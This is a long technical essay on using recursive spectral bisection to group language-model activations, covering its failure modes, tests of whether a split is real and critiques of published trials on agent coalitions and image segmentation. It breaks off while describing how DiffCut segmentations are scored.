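A binary tree can't represent a three-way division directly. Suppose refusals, code and conversation are three large groups of equal size, with similarity 1 within each group and 0.1 between any two. The second and third eigenvalues are then both 0.25. Separating any one group from the other two gives the same Ncut, also 0.25, so which group is split off first depends on sampling noise.

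The next cut separates the remaining two, so the leaves are correct, but the tree makes those two look related. Four equally distant groups can give 15 different trees, and five can give 105. The same ties occur in Nava and Wyart's theory, where a word with s equal branches below it has s − 1 contrasts with the same eigenvalue.

### Groups of unequal size and density

When groups are unequal, bisection can make a worse error by cutting through a group instead of between groups. In *Fundamental Limitations of Spectral Clustering*, Nadler and Galun scatter 1,400 points over a thin strip 8 units long and a small round ball just above it, with about half the points in each. Bisection cuts the strip crosswise and leaves the ball attached to one of the pieces.

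The eigenvector isn't to blame, because the Ncut itself prefers the wrong answer. With unlimited data and very short links, the weights of the links crossing the two cuts are proportional to

across the strip: 1/(2πL²)

between the ball and the strip: e^(−h²/2ρ²) / (Lρ√(8π))

where L is the length of the strip, ρ is the standard deviation of the ball and h is the height of its centre. With L = 8, ρ = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the second is about 14 times the first. The ball touches the strip along a stretch much wider than the strip is thick, so separating them removes more links.

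A different failure comes from the relaxation, and no choice of threshold can fix it. Guattery and Miller constructed a family of graphs where this happens. One such graph consists of 100 stacked copies of a double tree, which is two branching trees of 511 nodes each with their roots linked. Each node is also linked to its counterparts in the copies directly above and below. Cutting the 100 links between roots separates the graph into two equal halves. However, the Fiedler vector of the unnormalized Laplacian varies only from the bottom of the stack to the top, so every node in a copy has the same value. Any threshold therefore cuts between two copies, which removes 1,022 links.

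Spielman and Teng (2007) show that spectral partitioning works on well-shaped meshes and on planar graphs (those that can be drawn without crossing links) with bounded degrees, which helps to explain its success in engineering. A similarity graph of activations in many dimensions is unlikely to be either kind of graph. For cuts into exactly equal halves, *On the maximal error of spectral approximation of graph bisection* proves that the spectral cut can exceed the best one by a constant times n² links, where n is the number of nodes. This is about as bad as possible, since a graph has fewer than n²/2 links.

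Adapting the bandwidth to the local density helps in some cases. Nadler and Galun tested a method that does this, using several eigenvectors at once instead of recursion, on data with one wide group and two narrow ones. The method found all three groups when each held a third of the points, but failed at every setting when the wide group held 80%. The auditor's data has a large majority of ordinary answers, so it may well resemble the second case, though recursion may work better than this method did.

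Nadler and Galun also propose a test for whether to split a set. It compares how long a random walk takes to spread through the whole set with how long it takes to spread through each part. If spreading is much faster within the parts, the split probably separates real groups.

Spectral methods can work even when groups are unequal. In *Clustering Based on Pairwise Distances*, Arias-Castro (2009) proves guarantees that hold as the number of points grows, for clusters that differ in shape, size, dimension and density. The guarantees also cover a method that uses several eigenvectors.

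*Path-Based Spectral Clustering* (2017) changes the distance instead. It defines the distance between two points as the length of the longest hop on the path between them, using the path that makes this hop as short as possible. The paper gives conditions under which the eigengap then gives the correct number of clusters. All points in an evenly spaced row are equally far apart by this measure, so every cut has an Ncut close to 1, and any ceiling well below 1 leaves the row whole. This would be useful for gradual variation, but it wouldn't separate the strip from the ball, because they overlap. A few stray responses between two groups could also hide a real gap.

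### Language and refusal as crossed attributes

The auditor's responses might not form nested groups. Suppose half are in English and half in French, and half of those in each language are refusals. The similarity between two responses starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.2 if their languages differ and by 0.5 if their behaviours differ. An English refusal then has a similarity of 0.5 to an English answer, 0.2 to a French refusal and 0.1 to a French answer.

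For large groups, a contrast between the two values of an attribute with multiplier a has the eigenvalue

λ = 2a/(1 + a)

The Ncut is 0.33 for splitting by language and 0.67 for splitting by behaviour, so the first cut separates English from French. Within each language, the cut between refusals and answers again has an Ncut of 0.67. The tree puts English refusals in one main branch and French refusals in the other, and doesn't show that they are related. If the Ncut is capped at 0.5, the method stops after the first cut, and the tree has no separate clusters for refusals.

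Similarities multiply like this under a common view of how language models work, known as the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, a model represents features as directions, and an activation is roughly the sum of many of them. If the directions for language and behaviour are perpendicular, the squared distances they contribute add up. The Gaussian similarity turns a sum of squared distances into a product:

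exp(−(a² + b²)/2σ²) = exp(−a²/2σ²) × exp(−b²/2σ²)

The multipliers 0.2 and 0.5 correspond to distances of 1.79σ and 1.18σ. The order of the splits therefore depends on how far each feature moves the activation, not on how much the feature matters to the auditor. Doubling the distance between refusals and answers changes their multiplier from 0.5 to 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, and the tree then splits on behaviour first. Rescaling the coordinates could reverse the order in the same way.

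Real responses differ in many ways at once. Ten independent attributes with two values each give 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 responses provide only about ten for each. If bisection splits by the attributes in order of strength, the split on the weakest attribute is repeated in 512 separate branches. Nava and Wyart suggest that even single words combine hierarchical attributes with others that are discrete, such as gender, or continuous, such as the season. A tree can represent only the hierarchical attributes faithfully.

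The auditor can look for crossed attributes by comparing splits in different branches. For example, if the branch for each of two languages splits into refusals and answers, the auditor can subtract the average answer activation from the average refusal activation in each language. If the two difference vectors point in nearly the same direction, the two splits probably represent one attribute. The third eigenvector of the whole graph also separates refusals from answers in both languages, but recursive bisection never uses it.

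### Checking whether data fit a tree

A *cophenetic correlation* measures how well a tree reproduces the distances in the data. Each split gets a height, such as the average distance between its two sides. The cophenetic distance between two points is the height of the split that separates them. The correlation is computed between these heights and the original distances over all pairs, and it equals 1 for a perfect fit.

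The *four-point condition* tests the distances without building a tree. For any four points a, b, c and d, compute the three sums

d(a, b) + d(c, d), d(a, c) + d(b, d), d(a, d) + d(b, c)

For distances measured along a tree, the two largest of the three sums are always equal. When similarities multiply along the tree, the matching distance is −log of the similarity. The crossed groups give sums of 1.39, 3.22 and 4.61, so they don't fit a tree because the two largest sums differ. If every similarity between an English and a French response were 0.1, the sums would be 1.39, 4.61 and 4.61, and the four groups would fit a tree.

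| Data | Cophenetic correlation | Four-point condition |
|---|---|---|
| Four nested groups | 1 | Holds |
| Language and refusal, crossed | 0.90 | Fails |
| Eight evenly spaced points in a row | 0.69 | Holds |

Neither the cophenetic correlation nor the four-point condition is enough alone. The crossed groups have a high cophenetic correlation because the tree represents the largest difference correctly. The row passes the four-point condition because a row is a tree with no side branches, so passing the condition doesn't show that there are gaps between groups.

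Real distances are noisy, so the two largest sums are rarely exactly equal. The auditor can divide the difference between them by the difference between the largest and smallest sums. The result is 0 for a perfect tree and 0.43 for the crossed groups. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose four responses from 10,000, so the auditor has to use a random sample of them.

Aizenbud and colleagues use a related check on whole splits. They prove that a split respects the tree exactly when the table of similarities between its two sides has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of one another. With noisy data, they choose between cutting the Fiedler vector at zero and cutting it at its largest gap. They pick the cut that gives this table the smaller second singular value, which measures how far the table is from rank one. For the crossed groups, the English–French table has rows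 (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). Its singular values are 0.3 and 0.1, so its rank is clearly not one.

The auditor can also rebuild the tree from many random subsets of the responses and check whether the splits stay in the same order. Subsets without repeats are safer, because duplicated responses form tight artificial groups. With three equally distant groups, each one should be split off first in about a third of the trees. The crossed groups pass this check even though a tree is the wrong shape for them, because the first split is by language nearly every time.

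If the same leaves recur but split off in a different order, the auditor can replace the doubtful splits with a single split into three or more branches. Comparing eigenvectors one at a time would exaggerate the instability, because eigenvectors with tied eigenvalues can rotate freely among themselves. Nava and Wyart avoid this by comparing the spaces that the first k eigenvectors span. When three groups tie, the second and third eigenvectors may change completely from one subset to the next, while the plane they span stays almost the same.

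## Statistical tests of a split

An auditor who uses a t-test to check whether the two sides of a split really differ will nearly always find a difference, even in data without groups, because bisection has already sorted the responses by similarity. The t-test is the usual tool for comparing two averages and divides the difference between them by its standard error.

### Testing groups on the data that produced them

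Take 200 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and cut them at the mean. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, so the averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations. The standard deviation within each half is only 0.6, which gives

t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 19

Values of t above about 2 usually count as significant. A t of 19 corresponds to a p-value of roughly 10⁻⁴⁵, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups had the same true average. More data makes the error worse, and 10,000 draws give a t of about 130.

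The t-test assumes that someone chose the groups before looking at the data. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, simulated 2,000 datasets of 200 normal draws each and split each dataset with a standard clustering method. The t-test's p-values were far too small. They then divided real female Gentoo penguins, which should contain no groups because they share a species and a sex, into three clusters and compared every pair of clusters on four body measurements. The t-test found a significant difference in 9 of the 12 comparisons, while three tests designed to allow for the clustering found none.

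Holding back half of the data doesn't solve the problem. If the auditor finds the border with 5,000 responses and uses it to sort the other 5,000, the new responses are still sorted by position. In the normal example, fresh draws above zero also average 0.8. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows in simulations that a test on held-out data still gives far too many false positives.

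### Allowing for the clustering

Selective inference corrects a test for using the same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it. Gao and colleagues compare the observed difference between two cluster averages only with differences from datasets that would have produced the same two clusters. They move the clusters together or apart along the line between their averages, and find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. The p-value is the chance, if the true averages are equal, that a distance from this set is at least as large as the observed one. In one of their examples, the averages are 4 apart and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance above 2.8.

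In the example with 200 draws, the two halves meet at the cut, so on average they can move only 0.0125 closer before a point changes sides. If they can move exactly that far, the p-value is 0.37. If they could move 0.1 closer, the p-value would be 0.0004. The corrected p-value therefore depends on the empty space between the groups as well as on the distance between their averages.

It still isn't a test for a gap. Gao and colleagues treat each activation as a true position plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and their null hypothesis is that the two sides have the same average true position. Along a continuum that hypothesis is false, because formal responses really are more formal than casual ones. For responses spaced evenly along a line of length L and cut in the middle, the p-value is approximately

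p = exp(−L²/8σ²)

If the line is ten times as long as σ, p is about 4 in a million, regardless of the number of responses. If the auditor instead uses the standard deviation of all the responses as the estimate of σ, p is 0.22. Gao and colleagues prove that overestimating σ still controls the false positive rate in large samples, although it makes real differences harder to detect.

Gao and colleagues compute the set of surviving distances exactly for several kinds of hierarchical clustering, and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) does the same for k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) covers one coordinate at a time. For spectral bisection, the auditor would need Gao and colleagues' simulation method for other algorithms, which repeats the clustering on many shifted copies of the data.

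Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, avoid the shifting by making the clustering random. Their algorithm builds a tree from the bottom up and chooses each merge at random, with closer pairs more likely to be chosen. Because they know these probabilities, they can calculate an exact p-value for every merge, even when σ is unknown. In their simulations, this method detected real differences more often than earlier selective tests. The calculation is for merges, so it doesn't apply directly to a tree built by cutting. Its null hypothesis is also that all the points in the two clusters share one true position, which is false when the points vary continuously.

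### The dip test

A more direct approach is to look for a sparse region between two peaks. Hartigan's dip test works on a single list of numbers. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distribution of the numbers, which gives the share of values below each point, and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The test compares it with the dips of same-sized samples drawn from a uniform distribution, because in large samples the uniform distribution has the largest dip of any single-peaked distribution. The test is therefore conservative on bell-shaped data.

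Activations have thousands of coordinates, so the auditor first has to reduce each activation vector to a single number. *Clusterability test for categorical data* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual approach for numerical data, which is to project the points onto one dimension, for instance with principal component analysis, and then test whether the projected values have several peaks. In a language model with massive activations, the first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variance, may mostly reflect one oversized coordinate, and the test would miss a gap in any other direction.

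Testing each coordinate separately can also miss groups. Hivert and colleagues point out that a difference of one standard deviation in each of 50 coordinates is enough to separate two groups clearly, because the total distance is √50, or about seven standard deviations. But two equal bell curves have two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so each coordinate has only one peak. In their data on three penguin species, the dip test found a separation in only 2 of 12 comparisons, although the clusters largely matched the species.

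Testing a split along the direction that best separates its two sides is also circular if that direction is learned from the same data. With 500 responses and 4,000 coordinates, some direction will almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the auditor assigns the responses by coin toss. Holding back data does help here. The auditor can learn the direction from one half of the responses, project the other half onto it, and apply the dip test to all the projected values together. The test then no longer depends on which side of the border each response falls on, and a single bell-shaped cloud has one peak in every direction.

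Curved data can still produce a false positive. Points spread evenly around a ring pile up at both ends of any line they are projected onto. This gives the same two peaks as the Fiedler values of points spaced evenly along a line.

The dist-dip test doesn't require choosing a direction, because it tests the distances between pairs of points. If there are groups, distances within them should be short and distances between them long, giving two peaks. In many dimensions, noise can hide these peaks. Suppose each of 4,000 coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation 1, and two equal groups lie 10 apart. Distances within a group average 89.4 and distances between the groups average 90.0, but both vary by about 1, so they merge into one peak. The groups would have to be about 19 apart to give two peaks. Noise in real activations is concentrated in fewer directions, so the problem is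 probably milder there. Small groups are also hard to detect this way. If 40 of the 10,000 responses are strange, only 0.8% of all pairs consist of a strange response and an ordinary one.

### Comparing with data that has no groups

Another way to test a split is to simulate data without groups, cluster it in the same way and see how good the splits are. SigClust, a test by Liu and others, simulates from a single normal distribution. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, explain its measure, the cluster index:

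CI = (squared distances to each point's own cluster average, summed) / (squared distances to the overall average, summed)

SigClust splits the real data in two with k-means and computes an index that is lower when the clusters are tighter. It then does the same for hundreds or thousands of simulated sets. The p-value is the share of simulated sets with a lower index than the real data.

The simulated data must have the same covariance as the real data, meaning the same spread in every direction. A covariance matrix for 4,000 coordinates has about 8 million separate entries, but SigClust needs only the 4,000 variances along the principal directions, because rotating the data doesn't change the index. It also assumes that all but a few of those directions contain equal background noise. Using only the variances also works for a graph built from distances, unless the auditor rescales individual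 coordinates.

SigClust's null hypothesis is that the data comes from a normal distribution, so the test can reject it for data that has no gap but isn't bell-shaped. The table compares three sets of one-dimensional data with the same variance. The last column uses Gaussian similarities with a bandwidth of half the standard deviation.

| Data | Cluster index | Ncut of the middle cut |
|---|---|---|
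| Bell-shaped cloud | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Evenly filled line | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Two groups, four within-group standard deviations apart | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The evenly filled line scores better than the bell-shaped cloud on both measures. With 1,000 points, a test against a normal distribution would almost certainly give a significant result for cutting the line in the middle, even though the line has no separate clusters. A ring causes the same error, with a cluster index of 0.59 compared with 0.68 for a round bell-shaped cloud.

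Hennig and Lin (2018), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, make this point in general terms: rejecting a simple null model is often not evidence of clusters, because data can have other kinds of structure. They recommend a null model that includes all the structure that doesn't count as clustering. They fit it to the data, simulate m sets from it and compute

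p = (number of simulated sets that score at least as well as the real data + 1) / (m + 1)

Resampling the real data wouldn't work here, because any clusters would reappear in the copies.

Each dataset needs its own null model. Hennig and Lin's model for methadone doses taken by patients over 180 days accounts for the link between one day's dose and the next. Their model for snail species on Aegean islands accounts for neighbouring places tending to have similar species. They warn that p-values can be too low if another model without clusters also fits the data but tends to produce better scores. An auditor who simulates activations only from a normal distribution runs this risk, because the evenly filled line is such a model.

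### A procedure for one branch

These ideas combine into a test that the auditor can run before accepting a split:

1. Take the activations in the branch and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Build a similarity graph from these activations alone, find the best split and record its Ncut.
3. Draw 1,000 sets of the same size from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.
4. Run the whole pipeline on every set, with the same rules for centring, bandwidth and neighbours and the same search for a threshold. Record each Ncut.
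5. Count the simulated sets whose Ncut is no higher than the real one, add 1 and divide by 1,001. This is the p-value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with sets spread evenly along each principal direction, again with matching variances, and keep the larger p-value.
7. If it is below the level set for this branch, accept the split and test each side in turn. Otherwise leave the branch whole.

The auditor has to build a new graph from the branch's points in step 2. Reusing the nearest-neighbour graph of the full collection would drop the links from the branch to points outside it, whereas the simulated sets' graphs lose no links. The auditor could compare eigengaps instead of Ncuts, provided they use the same measure for the real and simulated sets.

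Step 4 repeats the whole pipeline so that the search for the best split is as likely to get a good score by chance in the simulated sets as in the real data. Kimes and colleagues measured the effect of using the same clustering algorithm on both. They simulated three groups of 50 points each in 1,000 dimensions, with the groups in a row and neighbouring groups 12 standard deviations apart. The standard SigClust test, applied at each node, found all three groups in 16 of 100 trials. A test that also compared cluster indices, but clustered the simulated null data with the same hierarchical algorithm as the data being tested, found all three in every trial.

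High dimensions still make groups harder to detect. The better version succeeded in 87 of 100 trials in two dimensions at a distance of 4, but in only 66 of 100 in high dimensions, even at a distance of 8. On a single normal cloud in 1,000 dimensions, it gave no false positives in 100 trials at any reported setting, where about five would be expected. Kimes and colleagues think the test may be this conservative because the covariance is hard to estimate from so few points.

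Step 6 removes the false positive on an evenly filled line, but other shapes can still produce one. A ring with the same bandwidth, relative to its spread in each direction, has an Ncut of about 0.18. This is lower than the bell-shaped cloud's 0.41 and the evenly filled square's 0.26, so the ring would pass both comparisons. If a plot of the first few eigenvectors shows a loop or a horseshoe, the auditor should fit a smooth curve to the data and simulate points spread along it.

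### Moving down the tree

A tree can have hundreds of branches, and at a 5% level about one in twenty false splits would pass. Kimes and colleagues therefore use a stricter level for smaller branches:

α(j) = α × (N(j) − 1)/(N − 1)

Here N(j) is the number of points in the branch, N is the total and α is the significance level for the whole tree. With 10,000 responses and α = 5%, a branch of 500 is tested at a level of 0.05 × 499/9,999, or about 0.0025.

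This keeps the chance of even one false split in the tree at or below α. False splits can only start at the highest branches that contain no groups, because the procedure never tests below a branch that fails its test. These branches don't overlap, so their sizes add up to at most N and their significance levels to at most α. The argument assumes that each test is accurate, which requires a good null model.

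The number of simulations limits how small a branch can be and still pass the test. With 1,000 simulated sets, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001, so no branch with fewer than about 200 responses can pass. A branch of 100 responses has a significance level of 0.0005, so it needs at least 2,000 sets. Kimes and colleagues also fit a normal curve to the simulated scores and use its tail to estimate smaller p-values. This takes fewer simulations but relies on the curve being accurate in the tail.

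They tested the procedure on gene activity in 300 tumours, 100 from each of three types of cancer. The top two splits separated the three types with nine tumours misplaced, and both were significant. The second had a p-value of 0.000015, against a significance threshold of 0.032. The next splits would each have divided a single cancer type, and none was significant.

Kimes and colleagues build their trees by merging, but the significance levels they recommend can also be used when splitting from the top down. *U-statistical inference for hierarchical clustering* (2018) tests whether a group is homogeneous, divides it if it isn't, and repeats the test on each part at the recommended level. Grabski, Street and Irizarry adapted the node-by-node test to single-cell data, which consists of counts of gene activity, by replacing the normal distribution with a model for counts.

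Stopping at the first failed test avoids misleading results further down the tree, but it also hides real groups that lie below an arbitrary cut. Kimes and colleagues note that half of a normal cloud isn't itself normal, so tests below such a cut can be significant without revealing anything interesting. In the earlier example of a long line with 40 strange responses at one end, the first arbitrary halving would correctly fail the test, and the auditor would never reach the strange responses. An auditor looking for rare behaviour should probably build the full tree, divide α equally among all the branches tested, and treat any significant split below a failed one as a lead to check on fresh data.

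### What stability can add

Repeating a split on random subsets is easier than simulating null data. von Luxburg describes the usual procedure, which is to cluster many subsets and average the disagreement between each pair of results. Very small subsets can destroy the structure, and very large ones will give results that agree whatever the data look like.

A real split must be stable across samples, except when several cuts are equally good, as with clusters at the corners of a square. Stability isn't sufficient, though, because data without clusters can also split stably. The evenly filled strip does, and so does an elongated bell-shaped cloud. If two samples of 10,000 responses are drawn from such a cloud and each is cut at its own mean, the two cuts disagree on only about 0.5% of responses.

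Ben-David et al. show that stability is a poor guide to the number of groups. For points spread evenly over an interval, k-means has one best solution for every number of clusters, so in large samples it is stable whatever number is chosen. Their second example runs k-means with three clusters on data from two separate intervals. If the intervals contain equal shares of the data, the algorithm is unstable because it can split either one. If one share is slightly larger, the algorithm always splits that interval in large samples, so it is stable even though the data has only two groups.

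Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) prove an upper limit on instability that depends on the share of the data close to the border, so a border in an empty region is stable. They also give examples of stable borders in regions that contain data, so stability doesn't prove that the region around a border is empty.

The amount of disagreement may still be informative. With an empty gap at the border, small shifts move no responses, compared with 0.5% for the bell-shaped cloud. The auditor can use the simulated sets from the branch test to estimate how much disagreement to expect without groups. Some researchers create null data by shuffling each coordinate separately, but this can leave real clusters in place. If two groups differ along only one coordinate, shuffling preserves both peaks in that coordinate. Von Luxburg says that in her experience, adjusting stability scores with null data often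 makes no difference, though she hadn't studied this thoroughly.

### Do melodies come in types?

Musicologists have sorted melodies by shape for more than a century. Frances Densmore divided Lakota songs into five classes in 1918, and David Huron's widely used 1996 scheme has nine, including rising, falling and arch-shaped. *Melodic contour does not cluster* (Cornelissen, Zuidema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such types correspond to groups in the data.

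One study tested phrases from nine collections of German, Chinese and Nova Scotian folk songs and Gregorian chant. It sampled the pitch of each phrase at 50 equally spaced points, so that short and long phrases could be compared, and applied the dist-dip test to the distances between phrases.

They first checked the test on two sets of artificial melodies. One set had no clusters, and the other had five well-separated clusters, made by keeping only the melodies closest to five chosen centres. On ordinary distances, the test missed the five clusters, with a p-value of about 1. They then reduced the 50 pitches to ten coordinates with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. On distances between these coordinates, the test detected the five clusters and correctly found none in the other set.

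The test found no evidence of clusters in the real phrases, with one possible exception, although Cornelissen and colleagues tried eight ways of representing pitch and three measures of distance. The exception was a representation based on the intervals between successive pitches, but with it the test also found clusters in the artificial set that had none. When they separated the phrases by length, the test found some clusters among phrases of up to five notes, which can take few shapes, and sometimes among those of about 15 notes or more.

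UMAP can create clusters that aren't in the data, which makes a negative result more convincing but would weaken a positive one. The artificial clusters used to check the test had clear gaps between them, so the check doesn't show that the test could detect overlapping types. The evidence is therefore strong against sharply separated types of melody but weaker against overlapping ones.

Cornelissen and colleagues also explain why the types had seemed real. Huron's scheme compares the average pitch at the beginning, middle and end of a phrase, and counts two averages as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance. Huron found four common types and five rare ones, each making up at most 1.2% of phrases. A small tolerance produces this pattern automatically, because two averages are then rarely equal. A later study used a tolerance of 0.2 semitones, whereas 1.4 would spread the phrases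 most evenly over the nine types.

In 2025, Goldstein and colleagues applied k-means to folk songs with four clusters and got rising, falling, arched and inverted-arch shapes, which seemed to confirm the four common types. Cornelissen and colleagues got the same four shapes from their artificial melodies, which had no clusters. The main directions of variation in smooth sequences resemble cosine waves, much like the eigenvectors of a line, and k-means tends to place its four centres near the first two. The shapes hardly changed when they repeated the analysis on resampled melodies, so a stability check would have supported four types that the data didn't contain.

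## Trials on data with known groups

Nobody knows the true groups in the auditor's 10,000 responses, so the tree can't be checked against them. Two trials have tested bisection on network activations where the true groups are known. Berg and colleagues planted teams among small neural networks and in prompts to a language model, while Couairon and colleagues used photographs with objects that people had already labelled. Both papers report good results, but in both trials the researchers gave the method help that the auditor may not have.

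### A graph of dependence between agents

In the graph of Berg and colleagues, the nodes are agents, and each agent has many recorded hidden states (the activations inside its network), one for each round of a game. The weight between two agents is the mutual information of their states, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]

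Here p(x, y) is how often the values x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. The result is 0 if X and Y are independent. If each takes four equally likely values and the two always match, it is log 4, or about 1.39.

Whole vectors have too many possible values to count, so the researchers sample eight hidden units from each agent. They sort each unit's values from 150 rounds into eight bins and average the mutual information over the 64 pairs. With so few rounds, even independent units appear slightly dependent, with mutual information of about 0.16 if their values fill all the bins. This bias is roughly the same for every pair of agents, so it doesn't create groups, but it makes strong and weak links look more alike.

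The auditor can't copy this graph directly, because mutual information requires many states per node, and each of the auditor's responses has only one activation vector.

Working pair by pair can also miss dependence that involves more than two agents, as Berg and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and a third agent's state is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so all the weights are zero, even though any two states determine the third.

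### Twelve agents in three groups

The main trial has twelve agents, each a small neural network. They are divided into three groups of four, and each group into two pairs. In each round, every group receives one of four group targets and every pair receives one of four pair targets. Each agent sees its own identity and these two targets, and chooses one of four actions. Its reward is the share of its group that made the most popular choice, plus 0.5 if its partner chose the same action.

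Berg and colleagues trained the agents for 20,000 rounds, in five runs with different random seeds. In four runs, the first cut separated one whole group from the other two. In the fifth, it put one agent on the wrong side. The researchers report that all six pairs stayed together at the next level in every run.

The result for the fifth run can't come from strict recursion. Once the first cut separates an agent from its partner, no later cut can put them in the same branch. The second-level test probably started from the planted groups instead of the branches from the first cut. If so, the trial shows that the method can find groups, and pairs inside known groups, but not that it can build the whole tree unaided.

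The shared targets are a bigger problem. Partners receive the same two targets, other members of a group share only one, and agents in different groups share none, so the planted tree is already in the inputs. Hidden units respond to their inputs even in a network with random weights, so the tree could appear in the activations before any training. Agents don't need to use the targets, because a group whose members always choose action 1 earns the full reward. Berg and colleagues report no test on untrained agents, which would have shown how much of the structure came from learning.

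A second experiment has the same weakness. Two agents from different groups swapped places after 10,000 of 25,000 rounds. Average reward dipped briefly, then returned to its old level, while the graph reorganized and its cuts recovered the new groups in all five runs. The researchers take this as evidence that hidden states can reveal a change that doesn't show in behaviour. But the swapped agents began to share targets with their new groups, so the graph could have changed before they learned anything. Average reward is also a crude measure of behaviour, and a record of which agents acted alike might have revealed the swap.

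### A control with separately trained agents

Agents can behave alike without depending on one another. To test whether the method can distinguish similar behavior from dependence, Berg and colleagues gave each of three groups a fixed random rule that turns eight numbers into one of four answers. They trained twelve agents separately, each to imitate its group's rule. Agents in the same group then agreed on 98.4% of answers, although they had never exchanged messages or shared a reward.

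When each agent received its own random inputs, the average weight within the two sides of the cut was only 1.01 times the average weight between them. When all twelve agents received the same inputs, clear blocks appeared for the three groups. The researchers call these blocks spurious because they come from similar responses to a common input.

The ratio of 1.01 was almost guaranteed, because fixed networks that receive independent inputs and exchange no messages have independent hidden states, whatever they have learned. Even agents trained to work together would have looked unconnected under this measurement. In the main trial, members of a group shared inputs while the researchers recorded their states. The two trials therefore differ in how the agents were measured and trained, so comparing them can't show that the method detects learned coordination.

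The false blocks are the more useful result for the auditor, because responses to similar questions share much of their input and may form a group for that reason alone.

### Why the agreement scores aren't comparable

Berg and colleagues also compare their method with clustering the agents by behaviour. They use the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and averages 0 for random ones. Clustering by behaviour scored 1.00, because it found all three groups of agents that share a rule. Cutting the graph of hidden states scored 0.22, which the researchers interpret as correctly finding no coalitions.

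A two-way cut can't score 1.00 against three groups. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, of which 18 lie inside a planted group. A perfectly clean cut into four and eight agents keeps 34 pairs together, including all 18. A random cut of the same sizes would keep about 18 × 34/66, or 9.3, of those 18 together. The index is then

(18 − 9.3) / ((18 + 34)/2 − 9.3) ≈ 0.52

This is the highest score a two-way cut can reach here, so 0.22 is about two fifths of the maximum. Behavioural clustering scored 1.00 only because it could make three groups. No single two-way cut gives exactly the reported 0.217, so the figure is probably an average over runs or comes from a division into more parts. The ratio of 1.01 is better evidence that the graph had no groups.

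### Four names in a language model

In the language-model trial, the nodes are the names of four people, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. Berg and colleagues wrote prompts about them and ran the prompts through Qwen3-0.6B. For each name, they recorded the activation at layer 14 of 28 in 200 differently worded prompts, then estimated mutual information from 32 coordinates per name. They repeated this with five sets of prompts, and shuffled which person played which role and which team came first.

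| What the prompts describe | Cuts that match the two-team split | Weight within sides / between sides |
|---|---|---|
| Two named teams | 5 of 5 | 1.09 |
| One team of four | 1 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Two pairs working together, with no team names | 5 of 5 | 1.08 |
| Four people who all work together | 0 of 5 | 1.01 |

The algorithm returned a split every time, even when the prompts described a single team. Only the low ratio and the disagreement between runs indicated that the split didn't reflect real groups. One match in five is about what chance would give, since a random Fiedler vector produces a particular two-against-two split about 22% of the time.

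The trial used four nodes and one cut, with no recursion. There are only seven ways to divide four names in two, so this is a much easier problem than finding a tree among thousands of responses. Even so, the odds of getting all five cuts right by luck are about one in 2,000. The five runs show that the result is repeatable, but they don't show that it generalizes, because they all used the same model, layer and set of templates.

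A ratio of 1.09 is small. With two teams, the average weight was about 0.45 within a team and 0.42 between teams, so most of the dependence was common to all four names, probably because changing the wording of a prompt affects all their activations at once. Berg and colleagues later give the two-team ratio as 1.16, probably by mistake, since that value comes from a different experiment. Without a null model, it is hard to know where between 1.01 and 1.08 a ratio starts to indicate groups.

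In another test, the prompts described a change of teams, and the cut matched the new teams, not the old ones, in all five runs. The researchers also tried prompts in which Alice and Bob were nominally a team but Alice actually worked with Carol. The cut followed the team names when the prompts included them. When the prompts left them out, it followed the working relationships, with a ratio of 1.19. Total mutual information was nearly the same in both cases, at 3.49 and 3.81, so the total alone would not have revealed the difference in grouping.

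A simpler explanation for some of these results is that teammates tend to appear close together in the text, as in a sentence that introduces Alice and Bob as Team Alpha. Shuffling the order of the teams doesn't change this. Qwen3 also processes text from left to right, so later words can't affect the activation at a name. If a prompt gives the team names first and the activation is taken at a person's first mention, the cut would follow the team names regardless of how the model processed later statements about who works with whom.

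In the case with the highest ratio, the prompts said that Alice worked with Carol, while Bob and Dave each worked alone. The cut had to produce two groups and put Bob and Dave in the same one, so reading that group as a coalition would have been wrong.

Berg and colleagues say this part of their study doesn't prove that a language model contains coalitions in the way a group of agents might. They recommend the method for flagging cases that deserve closer study.

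### Dividing photographs into objects

Photographs provide a much larger test, with thousands of examples and labels that other people made for other purposes. In 2024, Couairon and colleagues applied the full recursion to the activations of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Their method, DiffCut, works in five steps:

1. Add a little noise to a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and pass it through the first half of the network.
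2. Take the activations from the last attention block there, which form a grid of 32 by 32 patches. These 1,024 patches are the nodes.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of patches, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raise it to the power 10 to weaken the links between dissimilar patches.
4. Split recursively at the lowest Ncut, and stop when the Ncut exceeds 0.5.
5. Average the activations in each segment and assign every pixel to the segment it most resembles. Then refine the borders using the original pixels.

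The usual score is mean intersection over union. For each type of object, the area that the predicted and labelled regions share is divided by the total area they cover, and the results are averaged. If two regions of equal size each overlap the other by two thirds, the score is 50%. DiffCut doesn't name its segments, so the evaluation matches them to the labels in whichever way gives the best overlap.

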